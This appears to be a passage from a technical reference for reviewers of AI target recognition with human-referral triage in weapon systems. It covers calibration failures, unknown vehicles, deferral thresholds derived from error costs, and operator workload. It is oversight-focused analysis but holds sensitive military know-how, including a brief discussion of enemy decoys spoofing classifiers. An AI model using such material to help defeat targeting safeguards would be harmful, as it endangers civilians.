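The correction is simple arithmetic if the new share of hostile vehicles is known, but nobody knows it exactly, and the result is sensitive to it. If the true share were 1 in 20, a score of 0.95 would mean an even chance that the vehicle is hostile, not 28 percent. A very good classifier is less affected, since more of its scores would be 0.999 or higher. But the reviewer then needs evidence that 0.999 was calibrated in the first place, which takes thousands of test cases.

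### New sensors, angles and terrain

The calculation above assumes that vehicles look the same to the software in both places. Often they don't.

The best-known example is a US Air Force case from 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, about a test of an experimental target recognition program. The program first searched for one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant. It then searched for several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right about 25 percent of the time but confident that it was right 90 percent of the time. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) carried the story in its December 13 news roundup.

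If 0.90 was a typical score, a triage system with its upper threshold at 0.90 would have decided a large share of these cases without a person, and most of its answers would have been wrong. The evidence, though, is an officer's spoken account of a five-year-old prototype. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, and did not say how many images the test used or how the program calculated its confidence.

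Much more careful experiments have since reproduced the fall in accuracy. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used a collection of radar images showing 40 civilian vehicle types. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a paper by the collection's makers, describes it as more varied than earlier sets in scenery, viewing angle and radar band. Shaya trained a modern network on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. It correctly identified 96.8 percent of vehicles in new images of those scenes, but only 22.8 percent in factory, urban and woodland scenes.

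To find out why, Shaya trained networks on images with the vehicle blanked out. When the same scenes appeared in training and testing, a network still identified the missing vehicle 63.3 percent of the time, against 2.5 percent for random guessing, because it had learned which backgrounds went with which vehicles. Those associations were misleading in the new scenes, where accuracy rose from 22.8 to 30.8 percent when the background was blanked out instead in both training and testing.

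Viewing angle had an effect of similar size. Shaya kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the radar's depression angle, which is how steeply it points down. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Simpson's 25 percent also involved a steep change of view, but the sensors and targets were different, so the closeness of the last two figures is a coincidence.

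Triage can still send likely errors to the operator when accuracy is low, as long as the confidence scores fall too. Nearly everything would then go to the operator, and the system would be useless but not especially dangerous. Shaya published no confidence scores, so this experiment can't show whether they fell with the accuracy.

Lee and Kim's radar tests suggest that confidence scores can stay high when accuracy falls. Another of their networks, AConvNet, was nearly perfect on its training images and on the validation images set aside to check progress during development. On test images taken from other angles, it was right only 76.4 percent of the time, and its ECE was 0.183. If nearly all of that gap between confidence and accuracy was overconfidence, the average score was about 0.95. One training round earlier, the same network had been right on 93.3 percent of the test images. Its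 developers could not have noticed the drop without labeled images from the new angles, which a unit in the field seldom has.

Published studies of infrared detection mostly measure accuracy. In *WiSE-OD* (2025), one detector's performance fell from 77.6 to 7.9 out of 100 when the researchers added simulated snow to the images. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), on finding people in infrared images from drones, notes that developers of recent detectors aim for accuracy and do not evaluate whether the confidence scores are reliable. Operational figures are even scarcer. According to Military Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 put the accuracy of Maven, the US military's image analysis system, at roughly 60 percent overall and below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. The overall figure for human analysts was 84 percent. The data do not include Maven's confidence scores, so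 they can't show how many of its mistakes triage would have sent to a person.

### Types the software has never learned

A common way to handle unfamiliar objects is to reject anything with a low score. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) points out that this method assumes unfamiliar objects get low probabilities. Triage makes the same assumption when it depends on the referral band to catch these objects.

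The assumption that confidence tracks the chance of error is weakest for objects that are not in the catalog but closely resemble something in it. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, study this case with photographs of birds, aircraft and other subjects. An ordinary classifier accepts such objects as known types with high confidence. On a battlefield, one such object could be a civilian truck built on the same chassis as a military one, which an operator would particularly want to see.

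Software can make similar errors on types that it was trained on only from other angles. Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at the angle used in the test, and images of another 10 types only at a different angle. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network recognized the 10 types only 9.0 percent of the time. It assigned 89.5 percent of their images to one of the other 30 types, more than the 75 percent expected from random guessing.

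The network recognized the 10 types less often than when it had no images of any vehicle at the test angle, in which case it got 22.4 percent right. Shaya suggests that it had learned to treat the angle itself as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30. It recognized those 30 types 68.6 percent of the time, so someone who tested it only on them would have thought it fairly competent at that angle. Shaya calls the errors on the 10 types confident, but the experiment measured which label the network chose, not the score it gave that label.

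### Decoys and deception

The errors discussed so far are accidental, but an enemy can also try to cause errors. Reim (2020), in *US Air Force grapples with vexing problem of AI spoofing*, describes the Pentagon's worry that someone could deceive its AI programs into detecting targets that do not exist or ignoring real ones.

The score measures resemblance to the training images, so a convincing decoy gets a high score just as a real tank does. Triage makes this worse because no operator examines the most convincing decoys. Reliability tables offer limited help because they describe how often errors occurred in a sample of past cases, and an enemy who learns what the software accepts can produce more decoys that it will mistake for real targets. Testers can measure error rates for known kinds of deception, but a rate from one set of decoys does not transfer to the next.

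### Whether better software solves the problem

Developers have established remedies for these failures: they can recalibrate the scores, combine several networks, and add a detector for unknown objects. All three can help, and a system that uses none of them deserves close scrutiny. But each depends on an assumption that may not hold in the field.

Recalibration corrects scores that are consistently too high or too low. In the most common method, temperature scaling, developers divide the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the scores less extreme, and one below 1 does the opposite. Developers choose the constant that best fits a set of validation images. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors moved to new settings, notes that this method assumes the validation images come from the same distribution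 as the images the detector will process.

On Lee and Kim's radar data the method achieved very little.

| Network | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| AConvNet | 0.183 | 0.169 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

The standard network got worse because it had made no mistakes on the validation images. More extreme scores therefore always fitted those images better, and fitting gave a constant of about 0.03. Lee and Kim's own method, which estimates the error in each score from the network's internal layers, cut AConvNet's ECE to 0.085, but the scores were still off by more than eight percentage points on average. *Correctness Metric Matters* argues that, for infrared detection of people, the problem arises during training and rescaling afterward cannot fix it.

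Successful recalibration can correct the confidence scores without changing the order of the detections, for example by lowering every 0.97 to 0.85. The curve of error rate against share of detections kept then stays the same. The people who set the thresholds benefit from more accurate scores, but a wrong answer that ranked above most right ones still does.

To build an ensemble, developers train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of doubt. This should reduce the effect of accidents in a single training run, such as AConvNet's sudden drop, but only if the networks make different mistakes. Shaya trained each network from three random starting points and found that it used the background as a shortcut every time. A second network with a different design, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, depended on the background even more. Shaya did not test an ensemble,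 but networks that have all learned the same backgrounds could easily agree on the same wrong vehicle.

Combining different sensors seems more promising, since fog or darkness may defeat one but not the other. Suttorp and colleagues' detector scored 0.670 for accuracy with both thermal and ordinary video, against 0.604 and 0.598 with either alone. The detector also included a step to raise its uncertainty whenever the two sensors disagreed, but this made no measurable difference. At least 94 percent of the frames contained a drone and the sensors almost never disagreed, so the benchmark was too uniform to show whether the step would work when they did.

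Detectors for unknown objects are the most direct answer to gaps in the catalog, but their results vary greatly with which objects are treated as unknown. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained a network on five of the ten MSTAR vehicle types and treated the other five as unknown, then swapped the two groups. One standard detector, which measures how far an object's features lie from those of the known types, had an AUROC of 0.91 before the swap and 0.45 after it. AUROC here is the chance that a familiar object scores as more familiar than an unfamiliar one (*Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2024), so 0.45 is slightly worse than guessing at random. The detector caught 80 percent of the unknown vehicles before the swap and 9 percent after it. Lee and Kim's improved version caught 89 percent before and 35 percent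 after.

Their tests also show that a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most unknown objects. With the full set of training images, the standard detector reached an AUROC of 0.93 but caught fewer than 9 percent of the unknown vehicles. Its ranking was good, but the cutoff was in the wrong place, even though the researchers had set it from the training data, as a developer would have to. A reviewer should therefore ask what share of unknown objects the detector caught at the cutoff it will use in service.

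Chen and colleagues report better results when the decision to accept an object depends on whether there is enough evidence for the predicted class, rather than on whether the score is high enough. But they tested this on ordinary photographs, and Lee and Kim's results suggest that a method should succeed on several sets of unknown vehicles before anyone relies on it.

Shaya proposes a remedy that doesn't depend on the score. The system can compare the angle from which it took an image with the nearest angle in its training library for each target type, and refer the case to a person if the gap is large. Developers could add similar checks for a new sensor or for snow. This is probably the most useful suggestion for a triage system in the recent literature, because it would refer cases that are doubtful for reasons the score may not reflect. It works only for conditions that a machine can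 record, which excludes decoys and unfamiliar vehicles.

### What realistic tests can establish

The directive requires realistic testing. For a confidence score, the experiments above suggest that testers should withhold whole scenes, sensors, angles and vehicle types from training, then produce a separate reliability table for each. They learn much more this way than by randomly setting aside images, which is not enough. As Shaya notes, pictures of the same vehicle from neighboring directions are near-duplicates, and a random split puts some in training and some in the test.

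Testers also need enough cases in the top confidence band. If they see no errors in n independent detections, they can be about 95 percent sure that the true error rate is below 3/n. They therefore need around 300 detections without an error to support a rate under 1 percent, and around 3,000 to support a rate under 0.1 percent. They need that many in each condition, such as snow or woodland. Frames from one pass over the same parked truck are not independent, so 300 of them count as far fewer than 300 cases.

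According to a National Academies study of AI testing for the US Air Force, the people who will use a system should partly decide how much testing is enough. They are expected to compare the new capability with how they performed before they had it. For triage, that comparison should cover the detections the machine would settle on its own, because a system can outperform human analysts on average and still be confidently wrong about detections they would have judged correctly.

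These tests can show, sometimes with little effort, that a score is unfit for triage. They can also support the limited finding that, for the sensor, terrain and vehicle types tested, the machine was wrong in no more than a stated share of the cases it kept. Testers can then use the odds formula to calculate what that share would be if 1 in 10 or 1 in 50 vehicles were hostile. They cannot measure the error rate for vehicles nobody thought to include or decoys an enemy has yet to build.

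## Checking how the deferral thresholds were derived

A calibrated score gives the chance that an object is hostile, but how high that chance must be before the machine may act alone depends on how bad a false engagement is compared with a missed target. That is a value judgment. Every pair of deferral thresholds implies one, even if nobody wrote it down, and a reviewer can usually recover it from the thresholds and a few test results. The calculations below assume that every target the machine accepts is engaged, as in variant A, or in variant B when nobody uses the veto.

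### The cutoff without an operator

If there were no operator, the machine would have to either engage each object or leave it alone. Let p be the calibrated probability that the object is hostile. The penalty is c_fp for a false engagement, c_fn for a missed target and zero for a correct decision.

Engaging costs (1 − p) × c_fp on average, and leaving the object alone costs p × c_fn. Engaging is therefore cheaper when

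p > c_fp / (c_fp + c_fn)

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) sets the costs at 8 for a false positive and 12 for a miss. The cutoff is then 8/(8 + 12) = 0.4, so a weapon with these costs would engage some objects that are probably not hostile. The study's participants only labeled dots on a simulated radar screen, and nobody proposed these costs for a weapon. With costs of 20 for a false engagement and 1 for a missed target, the cutoff rises to 20/21, or about 0.95.

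Only the ratio of the costs matters, and a reviewer can get it from a cutoff t:

c_fp / c_fn = t / (1 − t)

A cutoff of 0.5 treats a false engagement and a missed target as equally bad. A cutoff of 0.90 treats one false engagement as being as bad as 9 missed targets, a cutoff of 0.95 as bad as 19, and a cutoff of 0.99 as bad as 99. Raising the cutoff by only 0.04, from 0.95 to 0.99, therefore multiplies the ratio by about five.

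This works only if the scores are calibrated where the unit uses them. In the earlier example, where 1 vehicle in 50 was hostile, a score of 0.95 meant a 28 percent chance that the vehicle was hostile. A unit that kept its cutoff at 0.95 there would be acting as if a false engagement were 0.39 times as bad as a missed target.

### Adding an operator

In Kaza and colleagues' simulation, a person who follows the instructions correctly catches 87 percent of hostile objects and wrongly flags 4.6 percent of the others. People do worse as their task load rises, but fixed rates are enough to show the method. The expected cost of sending an object to this operator is

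c_r + (1 − p) × 0.046 × c_fp + p × 0.13 × c_fn

The first term, c_r, is the cost of the referral itself, such as the operator's time. The second covers harmless objects the operator wrongly flags, and the third covers the 13 percent of hostile objects the operator misses. The machine should refer an object when this total is lower than the cost of both engaging it and leaving it alone. With c_r at zero, the two thresholds are the values of p at which

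lower: p / (1 − p) = (0.046 × c_fp) / (0.87 × c_fn)

upper: p / (1 − p) = (0.954 × c_fp) / (0.13 × c_fn)

| Cost of a false engagement and of a missed target | Machine leaves alone | Operator decides | Machine engages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 12 | Below 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.83 | Above 0.83 |
| 20 and 1 | Below 0.51 | 0.51 to 0.99 | Above 0.99 |

With the first pair of costs, the danger is at the high end of the probability range. Suppose 100 objects each have a 0.85 chance of being hostile. The machine engages all of them, and 15 are harmless. An operator would wrongly engage fewer than one of those 15, but would also miss 11 of the 85 hostile objects. The machine's false engagements cost 120 and the operator's mistakes would cost about 138, so the machine keeps the cases rather than deferring them to the operator. The operator is far better at sparing harmless objects, but the high cost assigned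 to a missed target outweighs that advantage.

With the second pair, the machine dismisses a large number of possible threats without anyone seeing them. Out of 100 objects with a 0.50 chance of being hostile, it dismisses all 100, including 50 hostile ones. The operator would have caught most of those 50, but would also have caused two or three false engagements, each weighted at 20, which slightly outweigh the benefit. A unit under attack might find these dismissals unacceptable, while a reviewer concerned only with false engagements might not notice them, since the machine uses no force in this band.

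Including a referral cost for the operator's time narrows the band. Kaza and colleagues use a referral cost of 0.5 in one illustration. Adding it to the costs of 8 and 12 gives a band from 0.08 to 0.78, so the machine would engage objects with up to a 22 percent chance of being harmless.

The full method has no fixed confidence band. For each possible task load, the software ranks the objects by how much referring them to the operator would reduce the cost, then chooses the load with the largest total reduction. An object with a confidence score of 0.80 might go to the operator in a quiet batch but stay with the machine in a busy one. A reviewer of such a system needs the method and the costs, because a pair of thresholds can't describe it.

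The participants did not know the costs used to set the thresholds. In a weapon system, this could mean the thresholds are based on one view of how serious a false engagement is, while the operators rely on their own, different view.

### Working back from two thresholds

The first example in this reference put the thresholds at 0.20 and 0.90 without giving a reason. If the operator never errs, the implied ratio is simple to calculate:

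c_fp / c_fn = lower threshold / (1 − upper threshold)

Thresholds of 0.90 and 0.20 imply a cost ratio of 0.20/0.10 = 2, so a false engagement counts as twice as bad as a missed target. Mindrup (2005), in *An Investigation of the Effects of Correlation and Autocorrelation in Classifier Fusion*, an Air Force thesis on telling friend from foe, happens to use costs that would produce exactly these thresholds: 10 for a false positive, 5 for a false negative and 1 for giving no label. At a score of 0.90, engaging has an expected cost of 0.10 × 10 = 1, and at 0.20, dismissing the object has an expected cost of 0.20 × 5 = 1. Both equal the cost of giving no label. Mindrup attributes the figures to a subject matter expert.

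Real operators make mistakes, so the full formula needs their hit rate h and false alarm rate f. With L and U for the lower and upper thresholds, it is

c_fp / c_fn = [h × L + (1 − h) × U] / [(1 − f) × (1 − U) + f × (1 − L)]

With the rates of 87 and 4.6 percent, thresholds of 0.20 and 0.90 imply a ratio of 2.2, close to the simple formula's answer. But for the band from 0.03 to 0.83, the formula gives about 0.2, far from the true ratio of 8/12, or 0.67.

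The same thresholds also imply how much the designer values an operator's time. With thresholds of 0.20 and 0.90, one referral costs about 0.09 of a missed target. Thresholds of 0.03 and 0.99 with the same operator imply a ratio of 2.9 and a negative referral cost, −0.10, which means that the design refers cases to a person even where this increases the expected cost of errors. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a designer who thinks a person should decide on the use of force, whether or not it reduces errors, would choose thresholds like these.

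*A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives general formulas for calculating thresholds from costs and "equivalent" costs from thresholds. It also points out that there are more costs than thresholds when referring a hostile object has a different cost from referring a harmless one. A reviewer must then get one of the costs from the developer before calculating the others.

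### Objectives that ignore false engagements

Developers often choose thresholds by maximizing a measure of performance, without specifying any costs. Muric and Minton's framework takes an objective and a review budget, the largest number of cases that people can review. It finds the pair of thresholds that does best on the objective within that budget. Repeating this for different budgets shows how much each additional review improves the result.

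The framework assumes calibrated confidence scores as well as the perfect reviewer mentioned earlier. Muric and Minton report that their record-matching software can reach an F1 above 0.985 out of 1, a common measure that combines false positives and misses, with people reviewing fewer than 3 percent of cases. They had no correct answers for this batch, so they calculated F1 from the software's confidence scores. If those scores were overconfident, the reported F1 would be too high.

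The derivation's main objective is the expected number of true positives, which is the sum of the scores of every case at or above the lower threshold. The upper threshold does not affect this sum, because a real match counts the same whether the machine or a perfect reviewer accepts it. The objective therefore does not limit false positives, which all come from cases above the upper threshold.

In the ten detections from the first example, the expected number of correctly identified tanks is 5.98 whether the upper threshold is 0.90 or 0.50, but the expected number of false identifications rises from 0.22 at 0.90 to 0.77 at 0.50. A system that called all ten objects tanks would have the highest expected number of correct identifications, 6.14, with 3.86 false ones and no work for the operator.

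Muric and Minton didn't test anything so extreme, since they kept the upper threshold at 0.50 or higher. They also warn that false positives often need tight control, and say that users could instead choose an objective that weighs each kind of error, though they leave that to future work. For a weapon that change is essential, because an objective that counts only true positives gives no weight to false engagements.

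Other common objectives also imply a weighting of the two errors. Maximizing accuracy treats a false engagement and a missed target as equally bad. Muric and Minton note that maximizing F1 without human review sets the cutoff at half the best F1 score. If the best score is 0.9, the cutoff is 0.45, which treats a false engagement as 0.82 times as bad as a missed target. A developer who says only that the thresholds "maximize F1" has therefore made a rather aggressive choice, perhaps without realizing it.

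The losses assigned to the two kinds of error also determine which cases a person should see. The mathematical argument for triage in the first section assumed equal losses, so the most valuable cases to check were those near 0.5. Suppose instead that a false engagement has a loss of 20 and a missed target a loss of 1, and that a perfect operator has time for four of the ten detections. The machine's cutoff is then 0.95, so without a check it would leave the detection at 0.93 alone, although it is probably a tank. Checking that detection reduces the expected loss by 0.93. Checking the one at 0.96 reduces it by 0.04 × 20 = 0.80, and checking the one at 0.47 reduces it by only 0.47. The operator should check the detections at 0.96, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.81, three of which the machine settled without an operator in the original example. If false engagements are much worse than missed targets, the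 cases that most need a person are ones to which the software assigns fairly high confidence.

### A dial for the commander

Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff argue in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal from the US Army War College, that commanders would not find it intuitive to relate the risk they will accept to a confidence threshold such as 0.90. They also consider a fixed threshold too rigid. If it is too high, analysts get more cases than they can check, and if it is too low, more errors pass.

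The proposed design gives the commander a dial for risk tolerance. For each detection, a controller combines the dial setting with the software's confidence and chooses minimum, moderate or maximum human involvement. At the maximum, people verify every step of the targeting process. At the minimum, software does everything up to the last step, when an officer decides whether to fire. The moderate level resembles the minimum, except that a person inspects the software's output if its confidence or its estimate of collateral risk fails a strict test. Since an officer always makes the final decision, the design is a form of variant C.

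The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to two categories. In the proposal's example, a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high. Four rules then apply, one for each combination, each with a weight of one quarter. Each rule assigns human involvement a value of 0, 0.5 or 1. The controller averages these values and selects the minimum level of involvement if the average is below 0.25 and the maximum if it is above 0.75.

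The programmer assigns those values. The rule for moderate confidence and moderate risk tolerance has a value of 0.5. If the other three rules also had a value of 0.5, the average would be 0.5, or moderate involvement. If they had a value of 0, the average would be 0.125, or minimum involvement, even though the detection and the dial setting were the same. A commander who turns the dial therefore makes only part of the value judgment and cannot tell what the setting means without the programmer's table.

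The proposal does recognize that costs vary with the situation, which a fixed threshold ignores. Lowrance and colleagues expect a commander to accept less risk in a city full of civilians and more when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. In the terms used here, the city raises c_fp and the attack raises c_fn. But both can happen at once, and a single dial cannot record which one the commander put first.

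Lowrance and colleagues had not yet tested the design in an experiment. They suggest that a later version could learn how much human involvement to require from whether people had corrected its past decisions. Nobody would then have written down the value judgment behind that requirement. To catch missed targets, they recommend that analysts spot-check sensor data without cues from the software. This suggestion is more useful to a reviewer, and spot-checking is also the only way to find out what the machine wrongly discards below the lower threshold.

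### Earlier work on withholding a label

Target recognition researchers worked on this problem long before the current interest in human oversight. They call a withheld label a "non-declaration". A non-declaration could simply mean that the system gave no answer, whereas triage sends the case to a person.

In *A Hybrid Template-Based Composite Classification System*, Turnbaugh (2009) traces the option of withholding a label to Chow's rule, which uses it when the highest class probability falls below a single threshold. Fumera and colleagues later gave each class its own threshold, because real systems only estimate the probabilities. Tortorella's 2000 rule, described in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), derives the threshold from the classifier's measured error rates and the costs assigned to correct, wrong and withheld answers.

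Turnbaugh's method withholds a label when the two best scores are too close together. In one example they are 0.48 and 0.42, a gap of about 13 percent of the full range of scores, which is 0.47. With these same scores, the system names a target if the required gap is 10 percent of the range but not if it is 20 percent. Turnbaugh notes that such limits can come from how much risk of critical errors decision makers will accept.

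*Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999), a study for a US missile defense organization, gives the clearest early account of where the costs of error come from. Its method combines four sources of evidence about an aircraft, such as its reply to an electronic query and what an observer sees, and assigns one of five labels from "friend" to "hostile". Generally, only "hostile" leads to an engagement. The costs of error are "subjective judgments on the part of command authorities", which depend on factors such as what enemy aircraft carry and the military and political consequences of killing one's own side.

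In Ralston's hypothetical example, nine in ten aircraft are friendly, and the system should declare an aircraft hostile only if the chance that it is hostile is at least 90 percent, given how serious each kind of error is. If all four sources point to an enemy, the chance is about 97 percent, which is enough. If 99 in 100 aircraft are friendly, the same evidence gives only about 73 percent. No combination of readings can then justify the label, so the best rule is never to declare an aircraft hostile. A reviewer can ask a modern developer under what conditions their method would rule out automatic engagement. If there are none, the method probably doesn't account for how rare real targets may be.

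### The objection to pricing lives

Many people would object to any formula that puts the death of a civilian and the escape of a tank on the same scale. Some engineers avoid such formulas because the costs of these errors are "difficult to quantify", as *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* (2008) puts it. That paper and Laine (2005), in *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, use limits instead, such as the highest acceptable error rate. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, do the same for systems that hand cases to people. Their limits can apply to one kind of error or to the share of cases the expert receives.

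The usual reply is that a limit still implies a ratio. Suppose a commander caps the share of harmless objects that the machine may engage. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the machine catches the most targets within that cap by engaging whenever the evidence is more than k times as likely to come from a hostile object as from a harmless one. The cap determines k, and the implied cost ratio is

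c_fp / c_fn = k × (share hostile / share harmless)

If k is 81 and 1 object in 10 is hostile, a false engagement counts as 9 missed targets. If the unit moves to an area where 1 in 50 is hostile and keeps the same cap, a false engagement counts as only 1.7 missed targets. A cap can also sound stricter than it is, since engaging no more than 1 percent of harmless vehicles would allow 49 false engagements among the 4,900 harmless vehicles in the earlier example.

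The reply's arithmetic is right, but it leaves part of the objection unanswered. The ratio describes how the system behaves, but a commander may have chosen the threshold for another reason. Someone who thinks soldiers must be nearly certain before they attack, however many targets escape, might choose 0.99 without believing that a life is worth 99 tanks. The formula also counts every false engagement as equally bad, whether the machine hits an empty truck or a full bus. Any single threshold has this defect, even if nobody specifies how bad each error is, because it applies equally to both vehicles.

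A reviewer can therefore use the ratio without accepting it as a moral theory. If the thresholds imply that a false engagement is less bad than a missed target, and the commander finds that appalling, the thresholds are wrong by the commander's own standards.

### Who should set the threshold

The developer knows the software best, but has no authority to decide how much risk civilians or soldiers should bear. The officials who review the weapon have that authority and can demand evidence, but they decide long before anyone knows where the unit will fight. The commander knows the place and the mission, but may be under pressure to protect the unit's own troops by putting others at greater risk.

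In the most defensible arrangement, the developer measures error rates and shows what each possible threshold would do. The reviewing officials set a range of thresholds that every unit must stay within, which they can write into the approval. The commander chooses a threshold within that range and takes responsibility for the choice. This fits Ralston's view that the costs belong to command authorities and the directive's emphasis on what commanders and operators intend.

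Commanders can make this choice sensibly only if they see its consequences as counts of objects. A statement such as "Of every 100 vehicles the machine engages alone at this setting, we expect 6 to be harmless" is much easier to judge than "0.90" or a position on a dial.

The reviewer should ask for a written record that includes:

- both thresholds, or the method that produces them if they vary with the task load
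- the costs, limits or performance measure behind them, with the name of the person who chose these and the reasons
- the operators' hit and false alarm rates, and the tests they come from
- the assumed share of hostile objects, and how the thresholds change if it is wrong
- the expected number of false engagements above the upper threshold and missed targets below the lower one
- who may change the thresholds during operations, within what range, and how the system logs each change.

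If the developer cannot supply the reasons, the reviewer can still calculate the implied ratio from the thresholds and the operators' error rates, then ask the responsible commander to accept or reject it in writing.

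## Measuring what operators add in the time they have

The thresholds in the previous section depend on how often the operator catches hostile objects and how often they wrongly flag harmless ones. These rates change with task load, tiredness, case difficulty and what the screen shows. A developer who measures them on rested people with plenty of time will get a referral band that doesn't suit a busy operator.

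### The radar-screen experiment

The study most relevant to triage is by Kaza and colleagues, with funding from Canada's Department of National Defence. Participants watched moving dots on a simulated radar display and could click a dot to see details such as its speed, altitude, origin, weapons and reply to an identification query. They then labeled the dot hostile or non-hostile by following a decision tree, which led from one reading to the next until it reached an answer. Someone who follows the tree perfectly gets the rates used in the previous section, 87 and 4.6 percent.

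The first of two experiments measured how accuracy falls as task load rises. Each person played 24 two-minute rounds, each with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects, and could rest between rounds. The computer randomly labeled any objects the person had not reached.

The second experiment tested whether it matters which cases a person receives. Kaza and colleagues used 12 batches of 30 objects. The machine had a simpler decision tree, which caught 81 percent of hostile objects and wrongly flagged 18 percent of the others. Each person worked on every batch twice. In one round the software referred seven objects at random, and in the other it referred those where a human decision would most reduce the expected loss from errors. The workload was similar, since 12 rounds produced 84 referrals when they were random and 70 to 100 when they were chosen.

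Choosing the cases worked better. The average difference in cost was over 25 times its standard error (t = 25.61, with 14 people), so chance is not a plausible explanation. That statistic does not give the size of the benefit. In earlier computer simulations with idealized operators, choosing the cases cut costs by at least 15 percent compared with random referral.

This is good evidence for choosing referrals carefully when time is short, but it does not compare triage with full review. In two minutes, a person has four seconds for each of 30 objects. With six minutes, they could spend 12 seconds on each and apply the better decision tree to all of them, including the twenty or more that the machine would otherwise label with its worse tree. A reviewer should ask why the operator has only two minutes.

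The participants were also civilian volunteers who followed a rule someone else had written. They did not have to work out what was near a target or whether to attack it.

The researchers excluded people who finished fewer than 55 percent of their tasks, which removed 10 of 28 people from the first experiment and 1 of 15 from the second. The first experiment had 252 objects over 24 rounds, so someone working steadily would fall below the cutoff only if they took more than about 21 seconds per object. Some of the ten may not have tried hard. But the published rates for that experiment describe the faster two-thirds of the group, and a military would need to know whether its own operators are that fast.

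### When cases arrive faster than decisions

Kaza and colleagues found that a very simple model roughly matched their measurements. It assumes that a person takes 12 seconds per case and therefore decides 10 cases in two minutes. The computer guesses the rest, calling about half of them hostile. With 15 cases, the rates are

share of hostile objects caught = (10 × 0.87 + 5 × 0.5) / 15 = 0.75

share of harmless objects wrongly flagged = (10 × 0.046 + 5 × 0.5) / 15 = 0.20

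Both are worse than the machine's 81 and 18 percent. The model's rates can differ from the measured ones by up to 10 percentage points, so the exact load at which the operator starts to do worse than the machine is uncertain.

We can see how the referral band narrows by putting these rates into the previous section's band formula, with penalties of 8 for a false engagement and 12 for a missed target.

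| Cases in two minutes | Hostile caught | Harmless wrongly flagged | Referral band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 87% | 5% | 0.03 to 0.83 |
| 12 | 81% | 12% | 0.09 to 0.75 |
| 15 | 75% | 20% | 0.15 to 0.68 |
| 20 | 69% | 27% | 0.21 to 0.61 |

The system still refers some cases at load 15, even though the operator does worse than the machine overall. The machine's 81 and 18 percent are averages over all its cases, and it does much worse on the doubtful ones. For an object with a 0.40 chance of being hostile, the machine's best choice has an expected loss of 4.8. Referring the object to the operator, even an overloaded one, reduces that to about 2.2.

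The change at the top of the band matters most for false engagements. At load 15, the machine engages objects with up to a 32 percent chance of being harmless, compared with 17 percent when the operator can keep up. A system that follows this method therefore uses force on weaker evidence when it is busy. How much weaker depends on the costs. With costs of 20 and 1, the band runs from 0.84 to 0.98 at load 15, compared with 0.51 to 0.99 when the operator can keep up. The machine then dismisses most of the cases the operator no longer reviews.

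Kaza and colleagues' full method mostly avoids overloading operators by limiting referrals, and in the second experiment it rarely referred more than nine cases. But this also limits how much a person can contribute. An operator who can decide 10 cases in two minutes sees a third of 30 objects and a sixth of 60. With 60 objects, better selection can make those 10 decisions more useful, but the machine still decides the other 50.

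Halving the time halves the number of cases an operator can handle before falling behind. At 12 seconds per case, an operator can make only five decisions in one minute, so ten cases in one minute produce the same rates as 20 in two. Those 12 seconds are for reading values off a panel and following a chart. An operator who needed a minute per target to consider what else was nearby would fall behind at the third case in a two-minute round.

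### What the system does with undecided cases

At load 15, the random guesses produce on average 2.5 of the roughly 3 false flags that 15 harmless objects would receive. Kaza and colleagues chose guessing as the timeout default for convenience, and note that a real application could use a different one.

The table shows three defaults for the same operator, who decides 10 of 15 cases in time. The last two columns give the total penalty for errors for 100 hostile and 100 harmless objects.

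| Default for undecided cases | Hostile caught | Harmless wrongly flagged | Cost at 8 and 12 | Cost at 20 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 75% | 20% | 462 | 420 |
| Hold fire | 58% | 3% | 529 | 103 |
| Engage | 91% | 36% | 395 | 737 |

The operator is the same in all of these rows. Switching the default from guessing to holding fire cuts wrongful flags from 20 to 3 percent, but 42 percent of hostile objects then escape. Engaging by default would catch most of them but wrongly attack more than a third of the harmless objects.

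A case that nobody decides in time effectively has no operator, so the cutoff for a machine working alone applies. With costs of 8 and 12, that cutoff is 0.4. Half the objects in this example are hostile, so engaging has the lower average cost. With costs of 20 and 1, the cutoff is about 0.95, and holding fire has a far lower average cost. The timeout default therefore involves the same value judgment as the thresholds, and a developer who justifies only the thresholds leaves part of that judgment unexplained.

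A developer might propose using the machine's own label when time runs out. If the machine did as well on these cases as on all the others, the combined rates at load 15 would be 85 and 9 percent. The actual rates would be worse, because the system referred these cases when the machine's confidence in its labels was low. This default would also turn variant C into variant B, since the machine could engage without approval.

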